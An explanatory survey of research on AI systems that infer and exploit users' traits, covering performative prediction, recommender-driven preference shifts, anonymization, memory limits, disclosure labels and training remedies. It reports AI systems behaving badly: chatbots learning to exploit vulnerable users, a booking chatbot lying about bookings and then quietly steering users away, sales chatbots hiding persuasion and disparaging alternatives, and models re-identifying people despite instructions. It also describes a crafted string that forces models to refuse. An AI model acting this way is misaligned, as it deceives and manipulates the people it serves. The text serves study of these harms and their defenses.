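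An unnecessary goodbye does little harm, but it shows a model learning a cue that accompanies approval instead of the quality people meant to approve. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where this mistake could do more harm. The live test measured reactions, so it can't show whether people were better off.

A system can also be trained on a forecast of users' later behavior instead of their immediate reaction. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, trained a model to predict how users would behave after each possible reply, including whether they would agree, gain an insight or return within a few days. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) used these predictions to choose replies in simulated conversations. Choosing replies only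 for predicted agreement increased predicted return visits by 95% as much as choosing them for a mix of 26 signals. But the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they were telling the chatbot less, not that they felt better. A company that tracked only return visits and distress would have seen both appear to improve.

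The researchers thought the single-goal versions were too risky to try on vulnerable people. But they trained a chatbot on the 26-signal mix and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 users, while a similar number used the existing version. Seven-day retention rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users showed more insight and positive emotion. By the company's own measures, training on predicted behavior can also help, but the test did not measure whether users' symptoms improved.

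### Making people easier to predict

A system can become more accurate by changing what people choose, as the software that showed Ana only loans did. Suppose a woman picks cooking videos half the time and news the other half. A system that always predicts cooking is right 50% of the time. If the service acts on that prediction by filling her home page with cooking videos, and she then picks them 80% of the time, the system's accuracy rises to 80%.

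Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If *M* is a predictive model and *D*(*M*) is how people behave once a company uses it, the error that matters is

*performative risk = average error of M on D(M)*

A company can reduce its model's prediction error by fitting the model to people's behavior or by shifting their behavior toward what the model predicts. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the behavior it brings about, so retraining on that behavior gives the company no reason to change the model. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining produces a stable model. Roughly, people's behavior must not react too strongly to changes in the model.

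In the example, always predicting cooking is stable. But if the service had started by predicting news and filled her page with it, she might have picked news 80% of the time, and always predicting news would have been stable too.

People often make predictions in order to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness to prevent it. If treatment works, the patient stays well and the prediction turns out to be wrong, so a hospital that rewarded only accuracy would penalize successful prevention.

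Hardt and colleagues propose a measure of how far a company can change people's behavior, in *Performative Power* (2022). For each change the company could make to its system, they compare what people would do with and without it:

*performative power = the largest average difference that any available change would make*

A video service's performative power over viewing time is the largest average change it could cause by reordering its recommendations, such as two hours a week. A monopoly can have a lot of this power. In the model in "Performative Power", two competing firms can have none if their services are perfect substitutes, because people can switch. A chatbot that has months of someone's conversations is harder to replace, so competition among chatbot companies may protect users less.

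### Recommender systems and changing tastes

Training a recommender system to maximize clicks over a longer period can give it an incentive to change people's tastes. Suppose a balanced news feed has a 50% chance of getting a click from a user each day. An angrier feed has only a 40% chance on the first day, but it gives the user a taste for such stories, which raises the chance to 60% on every later day. A system trained to maximize today's clicks will choose the balanced feed. Over ten days, however, the balanced feed gets 5 clicks on average and the angrier one gets 5.8 (0.4 + 9 × 0.6), so a system trained to maximize the ten-day total has an incentive to change the user's tastes. Carroll and colleagues add that recommenders may benefit from making people more predictable, since that can help increase engagement.

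In simulations, systems have acted on this kind of incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) used simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. Its method estimates, before a company releases a recommender, how the system would change people's preferences. Without a penalty for such changes, the recommenders moved the simulated users' preferences further from the researchers' benchmarks for safe change than they did with one. The researchers could not guarantee that the results would apply to real people, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world.

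Outsiders can rarely run such tests on real platforms because they need the company's permission, and Carroll and colleagues note that companies seldom grant it when the findings could hurt their reputation. Researchers have managed to test search engines without that permission. An experiment cited in *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, used a browser extension to randomly reorder people's search results and measure the effect on their clicks. The experiment shows how much ranking influences what people do, but a click on the top result doesn't mean that someone's tastes have changed.

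Measuring how much recommendations changed a person's tastes would also require knowing how those tastes would have developed without them. A viewer who watches more cooking videos after a year may have been influenced by the recommendations, or may have moved to a home with a better kitchen.

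## Limiting what a system can learn and personalize

Most of the harms described so far begin when a system learns something about a person. One defense is to stop the system from learning it, and another is to restrict how the system uses it. People can remove clues from their writing, companies can limit what their chatbots remember or act on, and governments could limit what goes into training. Each of these limits also makes the systems less useful.

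### Removing clues before sharing text

Some tools rewrite a message before anyone else sees it. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) describes the usual process. One language model, the attacker, guesses traits such as the writer's age, income and location, and explains each guess. A second model edits the passages that revealed those traits, changing as little as possible. A third checks that the text is still readable and means the same thing. These steps repeat until the attacker can infer nothing more or a fixed number of rounds has passed. For example, the Melbourne driver's mention of a hook turn might be changed to a complaint about a slow intersection.

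*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that cut the accuracy of open models' guesses from about 50% to under 5%. It uses a more precise version of the loop, which also tells the editing model which words the attacker relied on most. In addition, it ends the message with a string of text that makes the attacking model refuse to answer. Software finds this string by swapping pieces of it at random and keeping the changes that make a reply such as "I cannot" more likely.

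Most of the protection came from the string. On one set of invented comments, Llama 3.1 guessed 57% of traits correctly from the original text, 23% after rewriting, and none when the researchers added only the string. But if the model refuses, an attacker can still guess at random, which Yan and colleagues calculate would get 13% to 16% of traits right even with both techniques in place. An attacker who notices the string at the end of a post can also delete it.

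Finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which the researchers did not have for commercial models, so against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro they could only rewrite the text. Rewriting reduced the share of correct guesses from around 70% to between 24% and 42%, but attackers can now use newer models. Tests of such defenses often use older models. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026), for example, still used GPT-4 as its attacker.

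Having newer models rewrite messages reduces what an attacker can infer from them but doesn't prevent it. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that hides only the clues a message doesn't need to make its point. When GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro did the rewriting, an attacker could still infer 35% to 40% of traits, down from 61% to 65%. Results varied greatly by trait. In one test with DeepSeek V3.2, correct guesses of location fell from 59% to 10%, but guesses of income, the trait a lender would most want to know, were right about 74% of the time both before and after rewriting.

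Some attackers want to identify a person and can search the web to do it. For *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 interviews from Anthropic's public collection that an AI agent had already traced to likely speakers. They changed the interviews in several ways, then had three AI models with web access try to identify the speakers again.

| Change to the interviews | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful detail kept |
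|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| The earlier rewriting loop | 10–12 | 66% |
| Rewriting after a search for unusual details | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Replacing words at random, at the strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The third row is Li and colleagues' own method. It begins with a web-connected model that looks beyond a standard list of eight traits for other details that could identify the speaker. Li and colleagues don't guarantee that the method would withstand stronger attackers, and they warn that such protection is hard to future-proof.

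Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested defenses against stronger attackers. They generated interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, then used the 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 attackers had identified the person. After software masked the names, at least one attacker could still identify the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average attacker's success rate from 75% to 34% while changing less than 1% of the characters in the text. However, some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also mislead honest readers and could lead an attacker to the wrong person. Most people would be harder to identify than those in the study, who had all posted information about themselves online.

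Rewriting may protect the author better than the other people in a text. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the rewriting loop on court judgments that described four people on average. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the judgments to protect the person bringing the case, it protected 47% of that person's details, but only 36% of the details of everyone in the document.

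Chatbots tend to give worse answers to vaguer questions. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that hiding identifying details generally lowered performance, especially for the more capable models. Reversible changes, such as substituting another name, lowered performance less than deleting the name. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the least personal information that still produces a useful answer. For Ana, that would have to include the overdue rent, since the chatbot can't advise her about a debt she hasn't mentioned, but she could leave out her name and employer. A tool that checks each message separately can still miss what small disclosures reveal together over a long conversation, a risk that *CAMP* (2026) addresses.

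### Limiting what a chatbot remembers

Ana may prefer to tell the chatbot everything and control what it keeps. The obvious way is to delete information, but current deletion tools are crude. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot lets users remove whole conversations or individual saved facts. Deleted information can survive elsewhere, for instance in a paraphrase.

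Suppose Ana asks the chatbot to forget that she is behind on the rent. It deletes that note but keeps another saying that she wants cheap recipes until she has paid her landlord. If she asks whether she has money problems, the chatbot may reply that it doesn't know, but software choosing advertisements could still infer them from the remaining note. *MemCut* (2026) tests for this problem with 456 invented secrets and the evidence they leave across an assistant's memory. Its experiments on five memory designs and four models suggest that one bottleneck is finding all the entries that need deleting.

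A chatbot could also keep separate memories for health, money and shopping. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that many systems now put everything they remember into every prompt. A note about Ana's debts is then present even when she asks for a recipe. The benchmark measures two resulting problems: facts from one part of life influencing answers about another, and memories making the model too agreeable. Separate memories should reduce the first problem and may reduce the second. They would also block some useful connections, since a nut allergy mentioned in a health conversation ought to affect the recipes.

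Notes could also expire. Being behind on the rent is usually temporary, and a chatbot that still treats Ana as poor two years later serves her badly. Expiry would stop a company from building a record over many years, but it would do little to prevent inferences that need little data. Park and colleagues' digital twins were nearly as accurate with a fifth of each interview as with all of it. A chatbot with a one-month memory might therefore predict its users nearly as well as one that remembers for years.

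Keeping the data on the user's own phone or computer is a stronger limit, because the company doesn't receive it. This also addresses the complaint about domination better than a promise does, since the company can't open a stored forecast whenever it likes. The main drawback is that a personal device can run only a fairly small model, though that may be enough for some tasks. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to run the whole rewriting loop by itself, and on synthetic comments it balanced privacy and usefulness about as well as a loop using GPT-4.

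Local processing controls who holds the data, but the software can still use it against the phone's owner. A lender's app could detect that Ana is tired and show her a loan offer without sending any information about her to the lender.

### Using stated preferences but not inferred weaknesses

A limit on use would let the chatbot notice that Ana is exhausted but forbid it from using that to choose offers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes similar limits. Systems could freely adapt their tone, length, format and technical level. Sensitive topics and vulnerable people would require safeguards, including transparency and user control. Factual accuracy and safety information would be the same for everyone. Users could view, correct and delete what the system had inferred about them, and their stated preferences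 would override those inferences.

A stricter rule would allow systems to personalize only to preferences that people state. Ana could still ask for one change at a time to her sleep routine, and for free advice before any loan. The lender could no longer time its offer to her, but the chatbot could no longer notice that she was worn out and suggest leaving the decision until morning. An exception for inferences that serve the user would restore this help, but someone would have to judge what serves her, and the lender would argue that the loan does.

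Acting on stated preferences can also cause harm, as when a gambler asks for news of casino bonuses. Gârbacea warns that a system may gradually shift people's preferences toward whatever benefits its owner. A rule requiring the system to follow stated preferences would then protect the owner's influence.

It is also hard to check whether a company is obeying such a rule. A model can act on a person's weakness without recording it, and other signals can stand in for the forbidden one. For example, software that selects offers based on the time of day and the number of typing errors will find many tired people without measuring tiredness.

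Instructing a model to respect a limit does not reliably enforce it. When Wen and Li told the attacking models not to identify anyone, their average success rate fell from 75% to 22%, but one model still named somebody in 139 of the 143 interviews. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches. An auditor who read only the final answers would miss this. An auditor could test a chatbot that shows offers by sending it the same request with and without signs that the user is exhausted and comparing the responses.

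### Keeping research on human weaknesses out of training

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany asks lawmakers to limit what models learn about people in general by banning behavioral economics and neuroscience research from training data. The ban would cover work on loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain), herd behavior, anchoring and the effects of time pressure. Skladany argues that developers can't foresee every trick that gets a model to misbehave, but they can inspect a dataset before training on it.

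Under his proposal, companies would document what they excluded and disclose random samples of their data. Governments could try to extract banned material from finished models and pay outside hackers who succeeded in doing so. He would consider exceptions for medical research and for specialized educational tools unconnected to other AI systems.

Skladany expects companies to object that they can't make existing models unlearn this research, and replies that retraining is expensive but possible. He accepts that a system might discover human weaknesses by studying how people communicate, but he doesn't think this excuses companies from acting now.

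The second objection is stronger than he allows. The chatbot in the simulated therapy experiment learned to pick out exploitable patients by their favorite color. Its training data probably included some psychology, but no textbook contains that clue. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that uses data to learn what makes products look attractive and steers customers accordingly. In the model, AI benefits consumers when the superficial attraction fades quickly and harms them when it lasts. Such a platform needs data on its customers' behavior, which Skladany's ban would not restrict.

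Explicit knowledge of psychological tactics may also add little, as Sabour and colleagues found when they gave a manipulative adviser a list of them. Filtering would be difficult, because novels, sales manuals and forum posts are full of examples of people exploiting each other. Skladany cites China's censorship of discussions about Tiananmen Square as evidence that large-scale filtering works, but discussions of one event are easier to recognize. The ban would also make chatbots less helpful. A model that had never read about anchoring would be worse at warning Ana that a lender may quote a very high rate first to make the second look cheap.

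### Why opting out protects so little

Ana could refuse to let a company train on her data, but this would do almost nothing to limit what the company can predict about her. Suppose 10,000 people who shop at night have disclosed their incomes. From these, the company can estimate the share of night-time shoppers who are short of money to within about 1 percentage point. Removing Ana's record would not noticeably change the estimate, and even if half of the 10,000 withdrew, the margin of error would grow only to about 1.4 points. The company can then apply the estimate to Ana if it can see when she shops.

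Mühlhoff's idea of predictive privacy addresses this problem, which language models make harder to escape. Yan and colleagues point out that these models infer traits by reasoning about the text they are given, so they don't need to have memorized anything about its author.

Refusing to let the company profile her would help Ana more, if the company complied, because its software would have less information about her. But the refusal itself can reveal something about her. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) note in *Opting In?* that people who consent to AI training may differ systematically from people who don't. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 customers are short of money, and 40% of them opt out, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 80 people from each group opt out. If the company learned these rates from a survey, it would put the chance that Ana is short of money at 20% before she opted out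 and 50% afterwards.

People can share less online to avoid being identified, but Lermen and colleagues observe that the posts that let others identify them are the same ones that make online communities worthwhile. They also doubt that AI companies can reliably block attempts to identify anonymous users, because these attempts consist of harmless-looking tasks such as summarizing, searching and ranking.

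A collective limit would apply to everyone, whether or not they asked for it. If no lender could use signs of exhaustion to select offers, Ana would be protected like everybody else, and lenders could learn nothing from who had opted out. A ban on estimating people's incomes would protect even those who had never heard of the company making the estimates. But it would also stop a bank from using such estimates to tell customers about benefits they could claim, including customers who would gladly have agreed. Banning only one harmful use would block fewer helpful ones, though regulators would find compliance harder to check than with a ban on the estimates themselves.

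### The case against refusing personalization

Gârbacea argues that refusing to personalize does certain and ongoing harm, while the risks of personalization are manageable. Developers usually train a chatbot on many people's judgments, combined into a single score. If 60% of the judges prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the chatbot learns to be direct with everyone. With three independent preferences that each divide people 60 to 40, only 22% of people (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) are in the majority on all three. The judges are also predominantly English-speaking, Western and educated, so what most of them prefer may not be what most users prefer. Gârbacea concludes that a company that refuses to personalize imposes the majority's preferences on everyone, and considers this itself a form of manipulation.

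The main evidence on whether personalization is useful comes from LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. Gârbacea reports that personalized models did 15% to 30% better on it than other models. LaMP compares a model's output with what the user wrote or chose, so a better score shows a closer match to the user's habits, which may or may not benefit the user.

Uniform treatment doesn't seem to count as manipulation, at least under Susser and colleagues' definition. A standard style may suit Ana badly, but it doesn't exploit her weaknesses. Many of Gârbacea's examples, such as formality and level of detail, are also preferences users could state themselves, so a ban on exploiting inferred weaknesses would not affect them. The argument is stronger against blanket limits, such as erasing all memory after each conversation. A patient who struggles with medical language may be too embarrassed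 to ask for simpler explanations even once, let alone in every conversation.

In the largest persuasion experiments, personal information added very little to the chatbots' influence, which also weakens the case for blanket limits. Data limits can help more when the harm depends on singling people out, as when the simulated therapist mistreated a few exploitable patients and advised the rest properly.

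## Telling people what is predicted and helping them resist

Even with limits on data, a chatbot will learn a lot about the people who use it, so another defense is to tell them what it is doing. A notice could tell Ana, who is behind on the rent, that she is talking to an AI, that it has tailored its replies to her, that it has inferred she is tired and short of money, or that a lender pays for its recommendations. Each fact would let her do something different. A notice can also lower people's trust in a chatbot without changing their decisions, so it matters whether an experiment measured trust or decisions.

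### Labels that identify an AI

If Ana knows that software wrote a message, she can check claims she might have accepted from an experienced person, and she needn't worry that refusing is rude. Since August 2026, European law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to change how they respond to it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels made no significant difference to this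 increase, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same in live conversations. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy, following the most persuasive instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. People moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position when they saw no label and 13.1 points when they saw a prominent AI label. The study was large enough to rule out an effect of the label of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

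At least 98% of the people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 31% of the unlabeled readers in the American study thought an AI had written their message. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based messages may be credible whoever writes them. Style and taste may matter more in advertising. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-written advertisements lost 21.2 percentage points of preference when people recognized them as AI-written, but still beat human-written ones overall.

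### Warnings that a message is personalized

If Ana knew that a lender had picked its argument because she fears eviction, she could ask what it tells other customers. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning on political advertisements tailored to the reader's personality. The tailored advertisements kept a persuasive advantage despite the warning.

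People can get better at noticing when advertisements are targeted at them. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 828 people in which reflecting on an aspect of their own personality helped participants recognize advertisements aimed at them. But people can still find an advertisement convincing after recognizing that it is targeted.

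Even a perfect warning about personalization would do little where personalization adds little to persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, a warning that canceled the entire effect of personalization would have left about 95% of the persuasion in place.

### A dashboard of the chatbot's guesses

In 2023 Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. Weaver (2025) reports in *Inside the Black Box* that the exchange led Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg to wonder what else a chatbot assumes about its users. Their team built a panel beside the chat that shows the system's current estimates of the user's age, sex, education and income. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational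 AI* (2024) describes how the panel works.

The dashboard estimates a user's traits from the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes a conversation. The researchers took conversations in which they knew the user's traits and trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict each trait from these numbers. The dashboard runs the probes after every message, so the estimates change as the user talks. It uses the numbers instead of asking the chatbot about the user, since the chatbot's answer might have little to do with how it produces its replies.

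The same method lets the user change an estimate. Suppose the model's internal state consisted of only two numbers, 2 and −1, instead of the thousands in a real model. The probe for high income might multiply them by weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and add the results. The score would be 2.5, which a standard formula converts to a 92% probability that the user has a high income. To make the chatbot treat the user as poor, the dashboard could subtract 3 from the first number and 1 from the second, in proportion to the probe's weights. The score would fall to −2.5 and the probability to 8%, and the model would compute its reply from the altered numbers.

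A probe alone shows only that information about income is present in the model. Replies that change when the user moves the slider are much better evidence that the model uses that information. Wattenberg says the same system can give "diametrically opposed answers" depending on who it is talking to. Ana could use the dashboard to test a recommendation by setting her income to high and seeing whether the model still recommends the loan.

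In the team's study, 19 students tried the dashboard. After six exchanges its estimates were right 78% of the time on average, and less often for women. Participants trusted the chatbot more when its model of them was accurate and less when they saw biased answers. Some felt uncomfortable, though one said that if the model of them was always there, they would rather see it and be able to adjust it. The study is too small to show much about users in general, and it didn't test whether the dashboard helped anyone make a better decision or resist persuasion.

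The team built its prototype on an open model from Meta. Users of a commercial chatbot would need the company to provide such a panel, because outsiders can't read the model's internal numbers. At a workshop in 2025, Weaver reports, researchers proposed that companies give users access to the traits inferred about them. They also worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that malicious people could misuse dashboards. A car dealer's software, for example, could use similar readings to estimate how much a buyer is ready to spend. Ana most needs to see the system's estimates of how tired she is and how likely she is to take the loan, but neither is among the four traits on the panel.

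### Disclosing the chatbot's purpose

Notices seem to work better when they reveal what a chatbot is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which specified the position to argue for and told it to persuade with facts and conceal its goal. The group's views moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much as the others' did. They silently argued back more and were more willing to penalize the campaign behind the chatbot. They also kept talking for slightly longer than people who saw no notice, so they didn't resist by ending the conversation early.

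The researchers disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so it is unclear which disclosure made the difference. They measured opinions right after a short conversation. Opinions are closer to behavior than ratings of trust are, but they are still not votes or purchases.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured an actual choice by asking 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books it had favored. The last column shows the scores for their answers, with people who noticed nothing counted as zero.

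| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

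Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The reported standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the warning and labels may have helped a little. They clearly didn't bring the rate back down to the 27% seen when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first.

A label on a sponsored book doesn't show how the chatbot describes the others. In this experiment, the chatbot gave unsponsored books flat descriptions and added caveats, and participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it did this more. They knew that the chatbot would promote some products, but not that it would talk down the alternatives. The political notice did reveal the chatbot's method, which may be why it worked better. The subject may also matter, since people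 have more reason to defend an opinion on policy than to reject a novel that sounds good.

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. The chatbots had to tone down their sales talk to stay unnoticed, and the share of sponsored choices fell from 61% to 41%. A company that fears getting caught may therefore be less persuasive than one that only has to print a label.

### Advertisements inside answers

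An advertisement is harder to spot when it is part of a chatbot's answer. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its replies, choosing them partly based on a profile it inferred from the conversation. They had 179 people use it for tasks such as planning meals. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabeled ones, and some saw advertisements in replies with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Clicking the link opened a window that named the products and showed the profile.

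Most people who were shown advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realized that these were advertisements. One said it felt like the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of the people given the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four of 58 clicked on it. People rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful with unlabeled advertisements than with none. The label lowered their trust, and they said it made them less willing to follow the chatbot's suggestions.

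Many more people asked the chatbot about the advertisements, or told it to stop showing them, than clicked on the link. Companies could therefore disclose more by having the chatbot answer truthfully when a user asks who is paying for a recommendation. Users would still have to think to ask, and a company that wanted to hide the payment could instruct the chatbot to deny it.

Researchers have begun to test labels more systematically. *LLMAdBench* (2026) takes 258 conversations and places the same advertisement at different points in the answer, with and without a label. Participants must say which of two advertisements they would click, so the results can't show whether a label would lead them to click neither. Software might also detect advertisements on the user's behalf. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) tests whether detectors still work when a different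 model writes the advertisements or their style changes. An advertiser could easily make either change.

A user who suspects that an AI's recommendations are sponsored may be able to avoid them by changing the request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested language models that were gently instructed to recommend sponsored products, and tried four requests that an ordinary user could add. The most effective, asking for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. A table probably helps because it gives every option the same space, which makes the alternatives harder to neglect. The test didn't involve shoppers, though, and few would know to ask for a table unless a notice told them.

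### Training people to resist

Education could protect people from systems that don't disclose anything. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) created a 15-minute game in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates sample answers and picks the replies that people would reward, and sees how a model learns to use emotional appeals and personalization. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Afterwards, all 274 participants talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a "Featured" hotel.

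People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot. If 50% of people would otherwise go along with it, that reduction would bring the share down to 37%. The confidence interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the true effect could be slight.

The game also made people less likely to agree to worthwhile requests. Fewer players than video watchers donated to the charity, and fewer chose the featured hotel. Players still showed some signs of telling the requests apart. Those who agreed gave the charity an average of $72, compared with $63 for video watchers, and gave the chatbot with no cause $43, compared with $61. But these averages cover only the people who agreed, and everyone knew that no real money was involved.

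It is also unclear why the game worked. Players rated their own understanding of AI higher than video watchers did, but these ratings didn't predict whether they resisted. The researchers didn't check how long the effect lasted, which matters because people would take the lesson once and then rely on it for years.

### A second model that warns the user

People who are warned during a conversation don't have to remember an earlier lesson. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had a second language model read each conversation and privately advise the user when it detected manipulation. The user could ignore this advice. The 120 participants used an AI adviser to help them make decisions such as which applicant to hire or which fund to invest in. Half of the advisers were honest and half had a hidden goal.

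The advisers with a hidden goal got their way 65.4% of the time without warnings and 30.4% of the time with them. Warnings reduced this rate most in the investment task, by 45 percentage points, and least in hiring, by 19 points, a reduction that could be due to chance.

Because of false alarms, people who talked to an honest adviser made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often when they also had the second model. If a bad decision does the same harm whether the adviser is honest or manipulative, the warnings would do more good than harm only where more than about one adviser in five is manipulative. That threshold would be much lower where manipulation harms people more than excessive caution does, as it might with a loan.

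### Why notices can fail

People ignore many notices, as the "Sponsored" link showed, but a company can make one hard to miss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed their notice on a card before the chat and in a banner during it, and 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it. They caution that disclosing a purpose may have less effect as people get used to it. Someone who saw the same card before every conversation might soon close it unread, so it may be better to show such notices only when a chatbot is selling something or arguing for a cause.

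A notice can also lead people to trust a system they shouldn't. Students trusted the chatbot more when the dashboard showed an accurate picture of them, but a manipulative seller needs an accurate picture too. Some of the chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of its quality. A company free to choose what to reveal would probably reveal whatever makes it look attentive, and it could also lie about its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

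None of these experiments told people what they were predicted to choose. Ana could defy such a forecast, but she could also take it as a suggestion, especially if it came from a chatbot she relied on. Wrong guesses about traits can reinforce themselves in a similar way. If a chatbot wrongly infers that a user has little education and simplifies its answers, the user may ask simpler questions, which seem to confirm the guess. To test whether forecasts work as suggestions, researchers could tell some customers that they will probably accept an offer, tell others that they will probably refuse, and tell the rest nothing. If the forecasts do work that way, acceptance rates would be highest in the first group and lowest in the second.

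Knowing about a weakness doesn't always remove it, as with the openly timed loan offer. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes vulnerability as a relation between a person, a situation and a form of exposure. Someone who is hard to exploit may become easy to exploit after losing a job.

The book experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to tell people about sponsorship afterward. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. This was a mild test, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others and nobody could swap theirs for another. Ana's loan could cost her far more than a dollar. A notice would help her most if it came with something she could use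 at one in the morning, such as a button to hold the same offer until the next afternoon.

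## Training systems not to exploit what they predict

Training a model to understand people less would make it less able to help them as well as less able to harm them. For example, a chatbot that can't tell when a user is exhausted can't suggest waiting until morning to decide on a loan. Developers therefore have to preserve that understanding and change how training rewards the model for exploiting it.

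### Filtering out harmful replies

The most direct remedy is to stop a model from learning from harmful conversations. Williams and colleagues tried two versions of this remedy on the chatbots that had learned to exploit simulated users. They first mixed ordinary safety examples from two public collections into every round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior fell only slightly. Its scores on general tests for flattery and toxic language improved, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

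The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o mini, read the conversations and veto any in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried guiding the vetoes with a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cutoff at 2. In a fourth version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoing often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking task, vetoing stopped the chatbot from lying about having made a booking, but the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

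Suppose again that a harmful reply gets a score of 0.9 from an exploitable user and an honest one gets 0.6. If a filter discards nine in ten harmful replies, the remaining one still scores 0.9, so training still favors it. If the filter instead gives the replies it catches a score of 0, harmful replies average only 0.09, and training discourages them. But a subtler harmful reply that the filter catches one time in five still averages 0.72, more than the honest reply's 0.6.

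Both problems appeared in the experiments. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that passed. The filter missed much of the harm in the booking task and in a task where users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

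Other methods change how developers calculate the reward. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to influence people and hiding that incentive from the system. Developers remove the incentive by making influence impossible or by ensuring that it doesn't increase the reward. They hide it by training the system as if its outputs couldn't change something about the user, such as their tastes.

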